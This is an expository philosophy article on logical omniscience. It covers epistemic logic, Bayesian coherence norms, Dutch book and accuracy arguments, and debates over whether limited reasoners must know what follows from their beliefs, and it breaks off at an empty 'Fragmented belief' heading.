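# Logical omniscience and hidden implications: what limited reasoners have not yet derived

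## What is logical omniscience?

A reasoner is logically omniscient if it knows every logical truth and every logical consequence of what it knows. The standard models of epistemic logic, the formal study of knowledge and belief, describe such reasoners. Bayesian epistemology also does this, treating belief as a matter of degree and requiring those degrees to follow the laws of probability. No person, institution or machine is logically omniscient, and philosophers have argued since the 1960s about how much this matters for the models.

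*Slightly more realistic personal probability* (Hacking 2012, a reprint of a 1967 paper) begins with a passage in which the statistician Leonard Savage illustrates the difficulty with a bet. Suppose someone has to risk money on whether the trillionth decimal digit of π is a 7. The definition of π settles the answer, and the theory of personal probability requires her to act on everything that follows from what she knows, so she must behave as if she had computed the digit. Savage remarked that computing it would be wasteful if the work cost more than the prize. A sensible person who has not computed the digit will presumably treat all ten possibilities as equally likely and bet accordingly. Under the theory, this is a mistake, because she may only be certain that the digit is a 7 or certain that it is not.

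### The basic terms

A statement p entails a statement q, and q is a logical consequence of p, if q cannot be false while p is true. For example, "All men are mortal and Socrates is a man" entails "Socrates is mortal". A logical truth is a statement that cannot be false under any circumstances, such as "either it is raining or it is not". A body of beliefs has deductive closure if it contains everything that follows from it. If someone believes that every shop in town is shut and that the bakery is a shop in town, but has no view about whether the bakery is shut, their beliefs lack closure.

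A credence is a degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, so that a person who thinks rain as likely as not has a credence of 0.5 in rain. Credences are coherent when they conform to the probability axioms. Pettigrew (2020), in *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, gives these in a form that makes their logical content plain, writing c(A) for the credence in A:

1. If A is a logical truth, c(A) = 1.
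2. If A is a logical falsehood, c(A) = 0.
3. c(A or B) = c(A) + c(B) − c(A and B).

For two tosses of a fair coin, the third axiom gives the credence in at least one head as 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.75.

A possible world is a way things could be that settles every question, or at least every question under discussion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who wants to know whether there is a hen in the yard and whether there is a dog. Two yes-or-no questions give four possible worlds. Zoe cannot see the yard, but she has acute hearing, the hen clucks all the time and the dog never barks. If there is a hen and no dog, her hearing rules out the two worlds without a hen, leaving one with a dog and one without. She knows that there is a hen, because both remaining worlds contain one, but she does not know whether there is a dog.

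### Two forms of the assumption

The account of knowledge at work in Zoe's case goes back to the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka's book *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Logical omniscience follows from it in three lines:

1. A person knows p when p is true at every world compatible with her information.
2. If p entails q, then q is true at every world at which p is true.
3. So q is true at every world compatible with her information, and she knows q.

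Zoe therefore knows that there is a hen or a dog, and that if there is a dog, there is a hen. She also knows every logical truth about hens and dogs, including those that would take a year to read out. Jago (2006) observes in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience* that the result holds regardless of the sentence's length or the person's reasoning ability, memory and time.

Jago lists seven conditions that go under the name of omniscience, some harder to accept than others. It sounds almost trivial to say that anyone who knows a conjunction knows each half of it. It is odd to say that anyone who knows p knows "p or r" for any r, since r may concern something the person has never heard of. It is demanding to require that someone know every logical truth, or everything logically equivalent to something she knows. Closure under entailment is the strongest of the seven and implies the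 others, although getting from "she knows p" and "she knows that if p then q" to "she knows q" also requires allowing her to combine the two things she knows.

A less demanding logic of knowledge from the same family would not avoid omniscience, which follows from two rules that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, belong to even the weakest of these logics. The first is that a person knows every theorem. The second is that if she knows a conditional and its antecedent, she knows its consequent. When p entails q, "if p then q" is a theorem, so she knows it, and if she also knows p, she knows q. Epistemic logicians disagree about other principles, such as whether a person who knows something must know that she knows it, and the models can accommodate either view by changing which worlds count as compatible with a person's information. The derivation of omniscience uses none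 of these optional principles.

Hintikka did not think that real people are like this. In 1962 he replied that his rules concern what a person can defend. Someone may know several things without knowing what follows from them, but once an argument he would accept has shown him that q follows, it would be irrational for him to keep saying that he does not know whether q is true. Jago finds this reply empty when one tries to make it exact. If the test is which arguments the person would accept, the rules are wrong, because some sentences are too long for anyone to parse and some people reject parts of classical logic. If the test is whether a proof exists, the rules hold because the proofs exist, but this does not explain why the rules should govern knowledge. Jago's objection seems right, and it leaves the 1962 rules as an idealization that is useful for some purposes but still lacks a justification.

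By 1975 Hintikka had changed his approach. *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (Hintikka 1989), the reprint of his 1975 paper, calls the assumption that everyone knows all the consequences of what he knows "obviously mistaken". Hintikka blamed the usually unstated premise that every world compatible with a person's information is logically possible. Line 2 of the derivation depends on this premise. Someone who has not worked out the consequences of what she knows may have to consider "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions" (Hintikka, quoted by Jago). If such options count as worlds, p may be true and q false at one of them, and the derivation fails.

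The second form of omniscience concerns credences. One can represent these with the same worlds by giving each world a weight, where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. Then:

1. The credence in a statement is the total weight of the worlds at which it is true.
2. A logical truth is true at every world, so its credence is 1.
3. If p entails q, the worlds at which p is true are all among those at which q is true, so the credence in q is at least as great as the credence in p.

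If Zoe gives a weight of 0.3 to the world with both animals and 0.7 to the world with the hen alone, her credence in a dog is 0.3 and her credence in "a hen or a dog" has to be 1.

Line 3 follows directly from the axioms, so giving up talk of worlds would not avoid it. If p entails q, then "p and not q" is a logical falsehood and has credence 0, so by the third axiom c(p or not q) = c(p) + c(not q). No credence exceeds 1, so c(p) is at most 1 − c(not q), which equals c(q) because "q or not q" has credence 1 and "q and not q" has credence 0. The same applies to Savage's bettor. The digit of π follows from the definition of π and ordinary mathematics, so if she gives those premises a credence of 1, she must also give the right digit a credence of 1.

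The probabilistic form is more lenient in that it lets doubts about the premises accumulate. In epistemic logic, a person who knows each of a hundred premises knows whatever follows from all of them together. But a person with a credence of 0.9 in each of two statements may have a credence as low as 0.8 in their conjunction, and with enough statements it may fall to zero. Neither form allows doubt about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which philosophers call logical uncertainty.

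### The student and the truth table

Pettigrew explains why the assumption did little visible harm for a long time. Early applications of Bayesian methods dealt with problems such as deciding between two hypotheses about a coin's bias after twenty tosses. Anyone who understands such a problem can list the hypotheses and possible observations and easily see how they bear on each other. Requiring that person to be certain that a coin landed tails if it did not land heads is a very small demand. The axioms also have a well-known argument in their favour, which is that a person who violates them will accept bets that together guarantee a loss.

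Pettigrew's counterexample is a first-year logic student who has just learned to draw up truth tables. Her teacher asks her about Peirce's Law, the formula ((p → q) → p) → p, where the arrow means "if ... then" and makes a false statement only when its left side is true and its right side false. She understands the arrow and she can read the formula. The complete table has four rows:

| p | q | p → q | (p → q) → p | ((p → q) → p) → p |
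|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | T | T | T | T |
| T | F | F | T | T |
| F | T | T | F | T |
| F | F | T | F | T |

The last column contains only T, so the formula is a logical truth, and the first axiom required the student to be certain of it before she started the table. Pettigrew holds that she is surely not irrational to begin with some doubt and grow more confident as each row comes out true. This seems right, because after two rows she has no grounds for ruling out an F in the third, and if she claimed to be certain then, she would be guessing. Pettigrew, who takes the idea from Hacking, would say that a world where the formula is false is still personally possible for her, because her own experience and reasoning have not yet ruled it out, even though logic has.

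The example is a good one because so little is wrong with the student, who has not contradicted herself. Inconsistency and lack of closure are separate defects, and a body of beliefs can have either without the other. The student's explicit beliefs may be consistent but incomplete. In classical logic everything follows from a contradiction, so a person with inconsistent beliefs and full deductive closure would believe every statement. The probability axioms blur this distinction, because violating them in either way is called "incoherent". The student violates them with a credence of 0.9 in Peirce's Law, and so does someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.7 in no rain.

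The student has not forgotten anything either. If someone forgets a premise, they lose information, and closure no longer applies to what followed from it. If they forget a conclusion but keep the premises, closure does fail, but they may recover the conclusion by remembering it or checking old notes. The student has no earlier result to recall.

Finally, standard epistemic logic assumes that the person has considered the formula and grasps it. But people often do not know a consequence because they have never formulated it, or could not. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt Robert Stalnaker's example of William III of England, who could know that England was able to avoid a war with France but had no concept of nuclear war. Let p be "England can avoid war with France" and q be "England can avoid nuclear war with France". Then p is logically equivalent to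 "p, and either q or not q". The king knew p but could not even consider the longer statement, because it contains q. Standard epistemic logic cannot represent his situation because it fixes the basic statements at the outset and treats the person as aware of all of them.

Kubyshkina and Petrolo repair this by giving each statement a topic. They define a person as ignorant of whether a statement is true if she does not grasp its topic, or if her information leaves open both worlds where it is true and worlds where it is false. This handles the king's case but not the student's. The student grasps the topic of Peirce's Law, and the definition leaves open no world where the law is false, so she counts as not ignorant of it from the start. Lack of concepts and lack of inference therefore seem to need different treatments. Estrup (2025), in *The problem of logical omniscience*, goes further and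 argues that a full analysis of which consequences are accessible to a person must draw on semantics, pragmatics, computational theory and the philosophy of mind.

### Three ways of falling short

The student needs a few minutes. Other consequences are much further out of reach, and Hacking separates three cases.

In Savage's own case, anyone with a suitable program and enough computer time can find the digit of π, and the only obstacle is that the computation takes more resources than the answer is worth. Truth tables can also take too much work. Each new letter doubles the number of rows, so a formula with forty letters needs more than a trillion rows, and a student who filled in one every second would take nearly 35,000 years. The derivation cost of a consequence is the time, skill, search or computing needed to derive it from given premises. Estrup proposes a logical framework that models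 these costs by following an agent's inferences as she carries out a task using a strategy she has chosen.

There may also be no known method for working out the answer. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. A mathematician who had to bet on it in 1900 had no way to settle the question first. She could have tested numbers one after another, but because the theorem is true, she would have searched forever without finding a counterexample. The first proof came only in the 1990s. Advice to weigh the effort of computing the answer against the benefit of having it would not have helped her, because she knew of no computation that would produce it.

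The remaining case is the worst for the theory. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that no mechanical procedure can determine, for every statement in the logic of "all" and "some", whether it is a logical truth. A systematic search will eventually find a proof of any logical truth. If the statement is not a logical truth, the search may never end, and the person running it has no general way to tell whether to keep waiting or give up. A reasoner who was certain of all the logical truths, and of nothing else, would have sorted these statements correctly, which no program can do even with unlimited time and memory.

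## Do the arguments for coherent credences require omniscience?

Two arguments, one about bets and the other about accuracy, conclude that anyone whose credences violate the probability axioms is irrational. If the arguments are sound as philosophers usually state them, the student who has doubts about Peirce's Law is irrational, however sensible she seems.

### Sure losses

The betting argument goes back to the work of Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti in the 1920s and 1930s. A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose a person money whatever happens. The argument runs as follows:

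1. If a person has credence p in a statement, she should regard p dollars as a fair price for a bet that pays one dollar if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. She should be willing to buy or sell the bet at that price.
2. If her credences violate the axioms, there is a set of bets, each at a price she regards as fair, that together lose her money at every logically possible world.
3. Refusing all the bets would leave her better off at every one of those worlds.
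4. It is irrational to choose an option when another is better at every possible world, and credences that recommend such choices are irrational too.
5. So credences that violate the axioms are irrational.

Premise 2 is a theorem of de Finetti's. For example, someone with a credence of 0.7 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.7 that it won't will pay 70 cents for each of two bets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't. She spends $1.40 and gets back $1, so she loses 40 cents whatever the weather. In Pettigrew's more cautious version of premise 1, she only has to buy a bet when it costs less than the price she considers fair, but this reduces her loss by only a cent or two.

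Now suppose that the student has a credence of 0.6 in Peirce's Law and sells a dollar bet on it for 60 cents. The law is true at every logically possible world, so she will have to pay out the dollar and, like the first person, will lose 40 cents. But anyone who knows the first person's two credences can take her money without knowing anything about the weather. To be sure of a profit from the student, the buyer has to know that Peirce's Law is a logical truth, which the student herself does not know.

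One possible reply is that a real bet pays only when someone finds out the truth. A seller who takes 60 cents for a bet on an unproved theorem keeps the money until someone proves it, which may never happen. This reply has some force for remote digits of π but little for the student, because her teacher can settle the bet in a minute.

Hacking's reply covers the student's case as well. Being certain to lose money to someone who knows more than you does not make you incoherent. Someone who has seen a coin land heads can buy a bet on heads for 50 cents from a person who has not seen it, and be certain of a profit. The seller's credence of 0.5 was still sensible. The student is in much the same position as the seller, except that her buyer's extra knowledge is of logic.

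Hacking therefore made the axioms depend on what the person knows. Dogramaci (2018), in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, summarises the two revised axioms in roughly this way:

1. If a person knows that A is a logical truth, her credence in A should be 1.
2. If she knows that A and B cannot both be true, her credence in "A or B" should be the sum of her credences in A and in B.

The student may now have a credence of 0.6 in Peirce's Law until she learns that it is a logical truth. The person with a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.7 in no rain is still at fault. She knows that the two exclude each other, so the second axiom requires her credence in "rain or no rain" to be 1.4. She also knows that this statement is a logical truth, so the first axiom requires the same credence to be 1.

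People who satisfy the revised axioms can still make bets that guarantee a loss, but a buyer who knows no more than they do cannot know in advance that she will win. Suppose she did know. Then she would win at every world that is personally possible for her, meaning every world she has not yet ruled out. Since she knows no more than the seller, these include every world the seller has not ruled out, so the seller would lose at all of those. The seller's average result, weighted by the seller's own credences, would therefore be a loss, and the seller would not have thought the prices fair.

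Theories of probability can be ranked by what they count as possible. The least demanding theory counts anything the person does not know to be false, and the most demanding counts only what is true. The standard theory falls between them because it counts whatever is logically consistent. Under the most demanding theory, a credence of 0.5 in heads would be a mistake however the coin had landed. Almost nobody wants a theory of rationality like that, so defenders of the standard theory have to explain why logical consistency is the right test of possibility.

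### Accuracy instead of money

Many philosophers doubt that willingness to bet is a good guide to what a person should believe, and Pettigrew sets out the Dutch book argument without endorsing it. In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce published an argument that does not rely on bets. It starts from a measure of how far credences are from the truth. A common measure assigns 1 to each true statement and 0 to each false one, squares the difference between each credence and the assigned value, and adds up the squares.

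The person with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.7 in no rain gets a penalty of 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 whether or not it rains. Had she given each a credence of 0.5, the penalty would have been 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 in either case. She could therefore have been sure of greater accuracy without learning anything about the weather. According to the argument, it is irrational to hold credences when some alternative is more accurate at every possible world. A theorem shows that, if only logically possible worlds count, credences have such an alternative exactly when they violate the axioms.

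The theorem holds only for some measures of accuracy. The main condition is that a person should expect her own credence to get a lower penalty than any other. The squared gap meets this condition, but the plain gap does not. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in a statement expects a plain gap of 0.48 if she keeps that credence (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6) and only 0.4 if she switches to certainty, so she would expect a lower penalty for claiming to be sure when she is not.

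The accuracy argument applies to the student just as the Dutch book argument does. Her credence of 0.6 in Peirce's Law has a penalty of 0.16 at every logically possible world, while a credence of 1 has a penalty of 0. Dogramaci thinks this result has no bearing on her rationality, because accuracy is not the same as rationality. Someone who knows of no proof of Fermat's Last Theorem would become more accurate, but not more rational, by becoming certain of it. He is right about Fermat, but his reply doesn't explain why the accuracy argument seems to reveal a fault in the credences about rain.

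### Which worlds count?

Pettigrew locates the difference in a step that both arguments share. Each compares one option with another across a set of worlds, and its conclusion depends on which worlds belong to the set. Suppose that a world where Peirce's Law is false also counts, because the student has not yet ruled it out. The penalties are then:

| Credence in Peirce's Law | Penalty where the law is true | Penalty where the law is false |
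|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

No credence does better than 0.6 in both columns, since raising it increases the penalty where the law is false and lowering it increases the penalty where the law is true. She also no longer faces a sure loss of money, because she keeps her 60 cents at the additional world. No similar addition helps the person with the credences about rain, who has already ruled out every world where it both rains and does not rain.

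The two arguments rule out the same credences. Each world can be represented by a list with 1 for every true statement and 0 for every false one. A person's credences pass both arguments exactly when they are a weighted average of these lists. This holds for any set of worlds, whether or not they are logically possible. If the set contains just the logically possible worlds, the credences that pass are those that satisfy the probability axioms. If it contains the person's own open possibilities, the arguments support a weaker norm that Pettigrew calls Personal Probabilism.

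Pettigrew argues for the weaker norm by asking what goes wrong with stricter ones. If only the actual world counted, a person would be irrational whenever another choice would have turned out better, so carrying an umbrella on a day that stayed dry would be irrational. Another strict norm would count every way things could really have been, and nothing else. Stokely Carmichael, the American civil rights activist, later called himself Kwame Ture, so Carmichael could not have been a protégé of Ella Baker without Ture being one too. But nobody would call a person irrational for leaving open that only one of them was, if she had never heard of the name change. He sees no reason to be harsher about logic, for example when someone has not reasoned for long enough to rule out a world where the axioms of arithmetic hold and there are only finitely many primes.

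These verdicts rest on a rough idea of rationality as doing the best one can with limited resources and a limited point of view. A person is irrational to reject an alternative if she can see that it is bound to be better, but not if only someone better informed could see this. This idea extends Hacking's reply from bets to accuracy. It also explains why the objection to the credences about rain is good, since the person who holds them already has everything she needs to see that 0.5 and 0.5 would be better.

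Hacking came to treat a personally possible world as one compatible with what the person knows, whereas Pettigrew defines it as one that the person's perception, reasoning or other mental activity has not ruled out. Pettigrew uses this definition partly because some philosophers doubt that a theory of credences should rely on a separate notion of knowledge.

### Is the resulting norm too weak?

Personal Probabilism demands very little of someone who has done no reasoning. Pettigrew illustrates this with a person who has credences in three sentences, A, B and C, where C is in fact "A or B" but she has not attended to its form. For her there are eight ways to assign truth and falsity to the three. Every set of credences is a weighted average of the eight, so the norm permits them all, including a lower credence in C than in A. Its demands grow as she learns how the sentences are related. If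 her credences in A and B are 0.5 and 0.3, they grow as follows:

| What she has worked out | Assignments still open | Permitted credence in C |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 | Anything from 0 to 1 |
| C is "A or B" | 4 | From 0.5 to 0.8 |
| A and B also exclude each other | 3 | Exactly 0.8 |

Dogramaci argues that some versions of this approach yield a norm that nobody ever violates. He criticizes a proposal by the philosopher Robbie Williams, in which the worlds that count are those that might, for the person concerned, be the actual one. Williams places no restrictions on what might be true for someone, because he wants to leave room for doubts about even elementary logic, such as doubts about "p or not p" that arise from the Liar paradox ("this sentence is false"). Suppose that someone has a credence of 0.5 in rain tomorrow, 0.5 in snow and 0.75 in rain or snow. These credences are incoherent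 if she thinks that it cannot both rain and snow. But an interpreter can always say that she must think it might do both, which would make the credences coherent. Similarly, a student who has followed a correct proof and is certain of its premises can be less than certain of the conclusion without violating the norm, because for her it might still be false.

The charge relies on the principle that one should never call a person irrational when one could instead suppose, without any other drawback, that she leaves one more possibility open. Dogramaci says he has no argument for this principle. Pettigrew replies that the conclusion does not follow in any case. There may be no statement that everyone must be certain of, but this does not mean that each person is free to doubt every statement. For example, Pettigrew has taught logic for years and has checked many times that "if p then q" implies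 "if not q then not p", so he has ruled out every world where this fails. If a mental glitch left him with a credence of 0.5 in it, he would violate the norm.

This reply works because Pettigrew takes a person's open worlds to depend on what she has observed and inferred. Her credences may fail to reflect what she has ruled out. Dogramaci himself suggested that a defender of Williams would need an independent restriction of this kind. However, Pettigrew says little about when a mental process rules out a world. He offers one possible account, in which the process must be reliable and the world must not be among the possibilities it leaves open, but he does not commit to it. Until someone supplies an account, it will be hard to say in a disputed case whether a person has violated the norm or has merely not ruled much out.

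A related worry is that the norm excuses laziness, since someone who never reasons never acquires any logical obligations. Pettigrew answers that a person ought to work out a consequence when the expected benefit outweighs the effort, a rule he takes from Hacking. This lets him criticise someone who doubts an easy logical truth without drawing a line between easy and hard ones. The rule can also demand more of some people than others, so a logic teacher who doubts a standard law has less excuse than a student who would need ten minutes to derive it.

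Another objection is that the norm is still too strong. It requires a person to be certain of whatever is true at all of her open worlds, and she might not have noticed that a statement is true at all of them. Pettigrew replies that this cannot happen, because a statement is true at all of them only when her own thinking has ruled out the alternatives. This doesn't seem to follow. A student could fill in one row of the truth table for Peirce's Law on each of four days. She might then have ruled out every way for the law to be false and not notice on the fourth day that no rows are left. Pettigrew could say that she has not finished ruling things out until she puts the rows together, but then his reply would depend even more on the notion of ruling out, which he has not explained.

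### Omniscience as an ideal

Under the rule about resources, a being that could reason instantly and without using any resources would have no excuse for leaving any consequence underived. Pettigrew concludes that such a being ought to be logically omniscient, which defenders of omniscience will welcome. The being need not know every empirical fact, because gathering evidence would still use resources.

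Smithies (2015), in *Ideal Rationality and Logical Omniscience*, goes further and holds that logical omniscience is an ideal for people as well, so every gap in a person's logical knowledge is a departure from perfect rationality. Many people instead see logical omniscience as a false claim about rationality that belongs to a useful theory. Ecologists sometimes make a similar simplification when they treat population size as continuous, although animals come in whole numbers, because the mathematics is easier and the error does no harm.

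Smithies then has to explain why ignorance of logic is a defect of reason when ignorance of fact is not. The philosopher Richard Foley had objected that knowing all the empirical facts is also an ideal that people can approach more or less closely, yet nobody thinks it irrational to fall short of it. Smithies answers with a demon that controls how things seem to its victim. If the demon makes her see a tree where there is none, she may be perfectly rational to believe in the tree. But if it makes contradictions seem true to her and she believes them, it has damaged her rationality. The contrast is convincing for errors this basic, but it gives less support to full omniscience, because the student has simply not finished her reasoning, while the demon's victim can no longer reason properly. Smithies accepts that intuitions about the demon may not settle the matter, and he turns to a more principled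 argument from David Christensen.

Christensen gives the example of a hiker, Kelly, who is confident that anyone near a grizzly cub in the wild is in danger, and that she is near one, but is not confident that she is in danger. This is plainly a failure of reason. Christensen argues that removing every mistake of this kind would produce logical omniscience. The argument is stronger because, in the standard logic of "all" and "some", one can reach every consequence of a set of premises by a chain of simple steps. If each step is obligatory, the whole chain seems to be obligatory too.

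Dogramaci thinks that Kelly's mistake is serious because she ought to care whether she is in danger, and he builds his own norms for reasoning on this point. She has no comparable reason to care about most of what follows from her beliefs, so her case does not generalise. Christensen also compares perfect rationality with perfect chess, which is beyond even Garry Kasparov, but Dogramaci observes that a chess player must move on each turn, while a thinker is free to form no opinion. He adds that a perfectly rational person would always follow every norm of rationality, but "Calculate faster!" is not one of those norms, so a slow thinker with a poor memory might be perfectly rational.

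Another objection is that an ideal reasoner should sometimes doubt a logical truth even after proving it. Suppose a mathematician correctly proves a theorem, then gets good but misleading evidence that her coffee contained a drug that makes bad proofs look good. Smithies holds that she still has full justification for believing the theorem, although the evidence may prevent her from using that justification. Skipper argues in *Higher-Order Evidence and the Normativity of Logic* that even an infallible reasoner would be dogmatic to ignore evidence that her logical beliefs are irrational, and concludes that ideal rationality does not require omniscience. On this view, unlimited computing power would not be enough to make it rational to be certain of every logical truth.

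### Limited reasoners and the ideal

A natural objection to any such ideal is that people cannot be at fault for failing to do the impossible. Carr (2022), in *Why Ideal Epistemology?*, denies that this holds for ideal norms. She points to people with the delusion that one of their limbs belongs to someone else. When shown proof that the limb is theirs, they invent stories to explain the proof away. In some sense they cannot believe the truth about the limb, but they are still irrational not to. Carr does not think this example settles the matter, because in another sense they could believe it. Her main argument concerns the meaning of "ought".

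Carr adopts an account of "ought" on which a person ought to do the best thing possible given certain fixed circumstances, and speakers can change which circumstances they hold fixed. Suppose Kerry has a library book due at 6:00, and at 5:40 she is an hour away. She ought to return it by 6:00, but given where she is, she ought to return it tomorrow and pay the fine. Both statements are true under the same library rules, and the second takes her lateness for granted. Carr thinks norms of reasoning work the same way. A person ought never to forget her evidence, but if she has forgotten some, her credences ought to fit what she remembers. Similarly, the student ought to be certain of Peirce's Law, but given that she has not worked it out, she may also be right to have doubts.

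Carr also keeps the ideal in view because norms for limited reasoners depend partly on convention. She imagines a mathematician who infers in a single step, from the basic axioms of arithmetic, that every natural number is the sum of four squares. The inference can never lead from truth to falsehood, but ordinary standards count his belief as a lucky guess. Carr's explanation is that people can rely on each other's word only if they share a manageable set of rules, and different communities could have settled on different sets that served them equally well. She also sees no principled way to decide which limitations excuse a person. Slow thinking and limited memory seem to excuse people, while overestimating one's own driving ability does not, yet all three are facts about how human minds work.

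Thorstad (2023), in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?*, thinks that limits and costs matter for thinking in the same way as they do for acting. Nobody can have a duty to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London when there is a train, even for someone who could manage the walk. Similarly, it is often rational to use heuristics, which are simple procedures that ignore some of the evidence or draw only some of the inferences it supports. They save effort, may be all that a person can carry out, and are sometimes more accurate than complicated methods, which can mistake accidents in the data for patterns. A heuristic that is sensible overall will sometimes produce incoherent credences. Thorstad argues that criticism of a person's credences is misleading if it omits that she could have avoided the incoherence only by using a method that wasted time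 and effort.

Thorstad replies to Carr that theories of limited reasoners need not rest on convention, since they may tell each person to use the most accurate method available to her. To decide which limitations excuse a reasoner, he borrows a distinction from cognitive science between the fixed architecture of a mind and what goes on within it. The capacity of working memory is part of the architecture, but the beliefs it holds at a given moment are not. Thorstad proposes that only architectural limits should count as fixed when we judge how someone has used her mind. This excuses slow thinking but not overconfidence, as Carr's examples require. Training is a harder case, because the skill that separates a logic teacher from a beginner is not fixed, yet it greatly affects what each can infer in the next minute. Thorstad can treat this skill as a difference in the time and effort that thinking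 takes, so his criterion probably needs the help of his point about those demands.

*Robustness and the distinctive properties of epistemic ideals* (in press, 2026) challenges Carr on different grounds. It argues that results about idealised reasoners are robust only if they also hold in other settings, and that checking this requires theories of limited reasoners.

The two sides disagree less about ordinary reasoners than they seem to. Smithies accepts that everyday standards of rationality allow for human limits and tolerate some logical ignorance and error. Carr accepts that nobody meets the ideal, that coming closer to it is not always an improvement, and that theories of limited reasoners are worth having. Dogramaci is open to the idea that everyone has justification for believing every logical truth, provided that this only permits them to believe it and does not require them to. Thorstad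 suspects that there is only one kind of rationality and that it takes account of human limits, but he does not argue against studying ideals, and he allows that theories of ideal and limited reasoners may answer different questions. They can therefore all agree that, by everyday standards, the student may have doubts about Peirce's Law before she draws up the table. They disagree about whether those doubts still fall short of some higher standard that applies to her.

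## How much logic can be demanded of a reasoner with limited time?

The student can be excused for doubting Peirce's Law, but nobody who understands the words can be excused for being more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Elga and Rayo (2021) use the weather example in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* to show that people who need not be logically omniscient must still meet some logical requirements. A theory of ordinary rationality therefore needs a standard that people can meet and that still rules out mistakes like the one about the weather.

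### The cost of full coherence

Checking by truth table whether a person's beliefs are consistent may require going through 2ⁿ rows if the beliefs are built from n independent statements, each of which can be true or false regardless of the others. In the 1980s the philosopher Christopher Cherniak calculated that, even on an impossibly fast computer, checking a table for about 138 independent statements would take longer than the age of the universe, which is about 13.8 billion years. If the computer takes as long over each row as light takes to cross a proton, about 5.6 × 10⁻²⁴ seconds, the table's roughly 3.5 × 10⁴¹ rows would take about 62 billion years. On these assumptions 136 statements would already be too many, and doubling the computer's speed would allow only one more statement.

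Truth tables are a clumsy method, however. Some programs quickly settle many formulas with thousands of letters by skipping most of the rows. Computational complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory problems require, gives a better reason to think that full coherence is out of reach. A formula built from "and", "or" and "not" is a tautology if it is true in every row. If it is not a tautology, a single row where it is false proves this, and anyone who is given the row can check it quickly. Problems whose "no" answers have short proofs that can be checked quickly make up the class coNP. Tautology testing is coNP-complete, which means that it belongs to this class and that one can quickly translate every other problem in the class into a tautology test. A method that was fast for all formulas would therefore give fast methods for all those other problems too. A method is "fast"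 if the time it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the formula. Nobody has found a fast method for all formulas, and most computer scientists believe there is none, although they have not proved it. For statements with "all" and "some", Church and Turing proved that no method, fast or slow, works in every case.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, argues that even when we know a problem can be computed, the amount of computing it takes is more than a practical matter. He thinks complexity theory can illuminate several philosophical problems, including logical omniscience. Smithies could reply that an ideal nobody can reach is still an ideal. But complexity theory shows that the obstacle isn't peculiar to human brains, since a much faster reasoner would face it with only a few more statements to consider.

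A person can satisfy the probability axioms with little computation by picking one row of the truth table and being certain that it describes the world. Her credence in any formula is then 1 or 0, and she can work it out by evaluating the formula in that row. But this makes her certain about everything, including next year's weather. The difficulty arises if she instead gives every row a positive probability, because her credence in a formula is then 1 exactly when the formula is a tautology. A fast way of calculating her credences would therefore also be a fast test for tautologies.

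### Demanding only the obvious

An obvious retreat is to require people to respect only the easy entailments. Elga and Rayo say that a person's credences respect an entailment from A to B when her credence in B is at least as great as her credence in A. The proposal is that she must respect every entailment that is obvious to anyone who understands the sentences, and may fail to respect the others. Their proof that this cannot work is short:

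1. Take a chain of sentences A₁, A₂, ..., Aₙ in which each obviously entails the next.
2. If she respects every step, then c(A₁) ≤ c(A₂), c(A₂) ≤ c(A₃), and so on to the end.
3. It follows that c(A₁) ≤ c(Aₙ).
4. So she also respects the entailment from A₁ to Aₙ, even if the chain is so long that nobody could see the connection.

In most proofs, a line depends on several earlier lines. We can still turn such a proof into a chain by making each sentence the conjunction of all the lines so far, so that the first sentence contains the axioms and the last contains the theorem. A conjunction of a thousand lines may be too long for anything about it to be obvious, but this problem does not arise in a long calculation where each line only rewrites the previous one.

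Skipper and Bjerring, in *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, reach a similar result for the impossible worlds that Hintikka introduced. If we admit only impossible worlds that obey every trivial entailment, the only worlds left are those that obey the whole of logic. Suppose A entails B, but at some world A is true and B is not. B can be proved from A in simple steps, and some line of that proof must be untrue at this world although the lines it depends on are true. The world therefore breaks a trivial entailment. The argument works even though "trivial" is vague, provided that it covers the simple rules from which proofs are built.

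Other restrictions on impossible worlds work no better. If the worlds must obey some weaker logic, a person becomes omniscient about that logic, which may also be far too hard for her to achieve. If they obey no logic, she may be certain that it is sunny and windy but have no confidence that it is sunny.

One possible repair is to let a person lose a little confidence at each step, which prevents the collapse into omniscience. If she may lose at most 0.001 per step, her credence after n steps must be at least c(A₁) − 0.001n. If she is certain of the premises, she then needs a credence of at least 0.99 in a conclusion ten steps away and 0.9 in one a hundred steps away. After a thousand steps her credence may have fallen from 1 to 0, so the rule doesn't limit how low her credence can be in the conclusions of very long proofs.

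But the repaired rule is too lenient about obvious steps. It allows a person to have a credence of 0.5005 in "it is sunny and windy" and 0.5 in "it is sunny", although she could see the mistake without effort. The rule is also too strict about short proofs that nobody has found. If a theorem has a fifty-step proof from premises she is certain of, her credence in it must be at least 0.95, but even with only ten possible moves at each step, she would have 10⁵⁰ sequences to search. Changing the allowance reduces one problem and worsens the other. One also cannot defend the allowance as a margin for slips in reasoning, because a person can slip only in steps she has taken, and the rule applies to proofs she has never seen.

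### Fragmented belief

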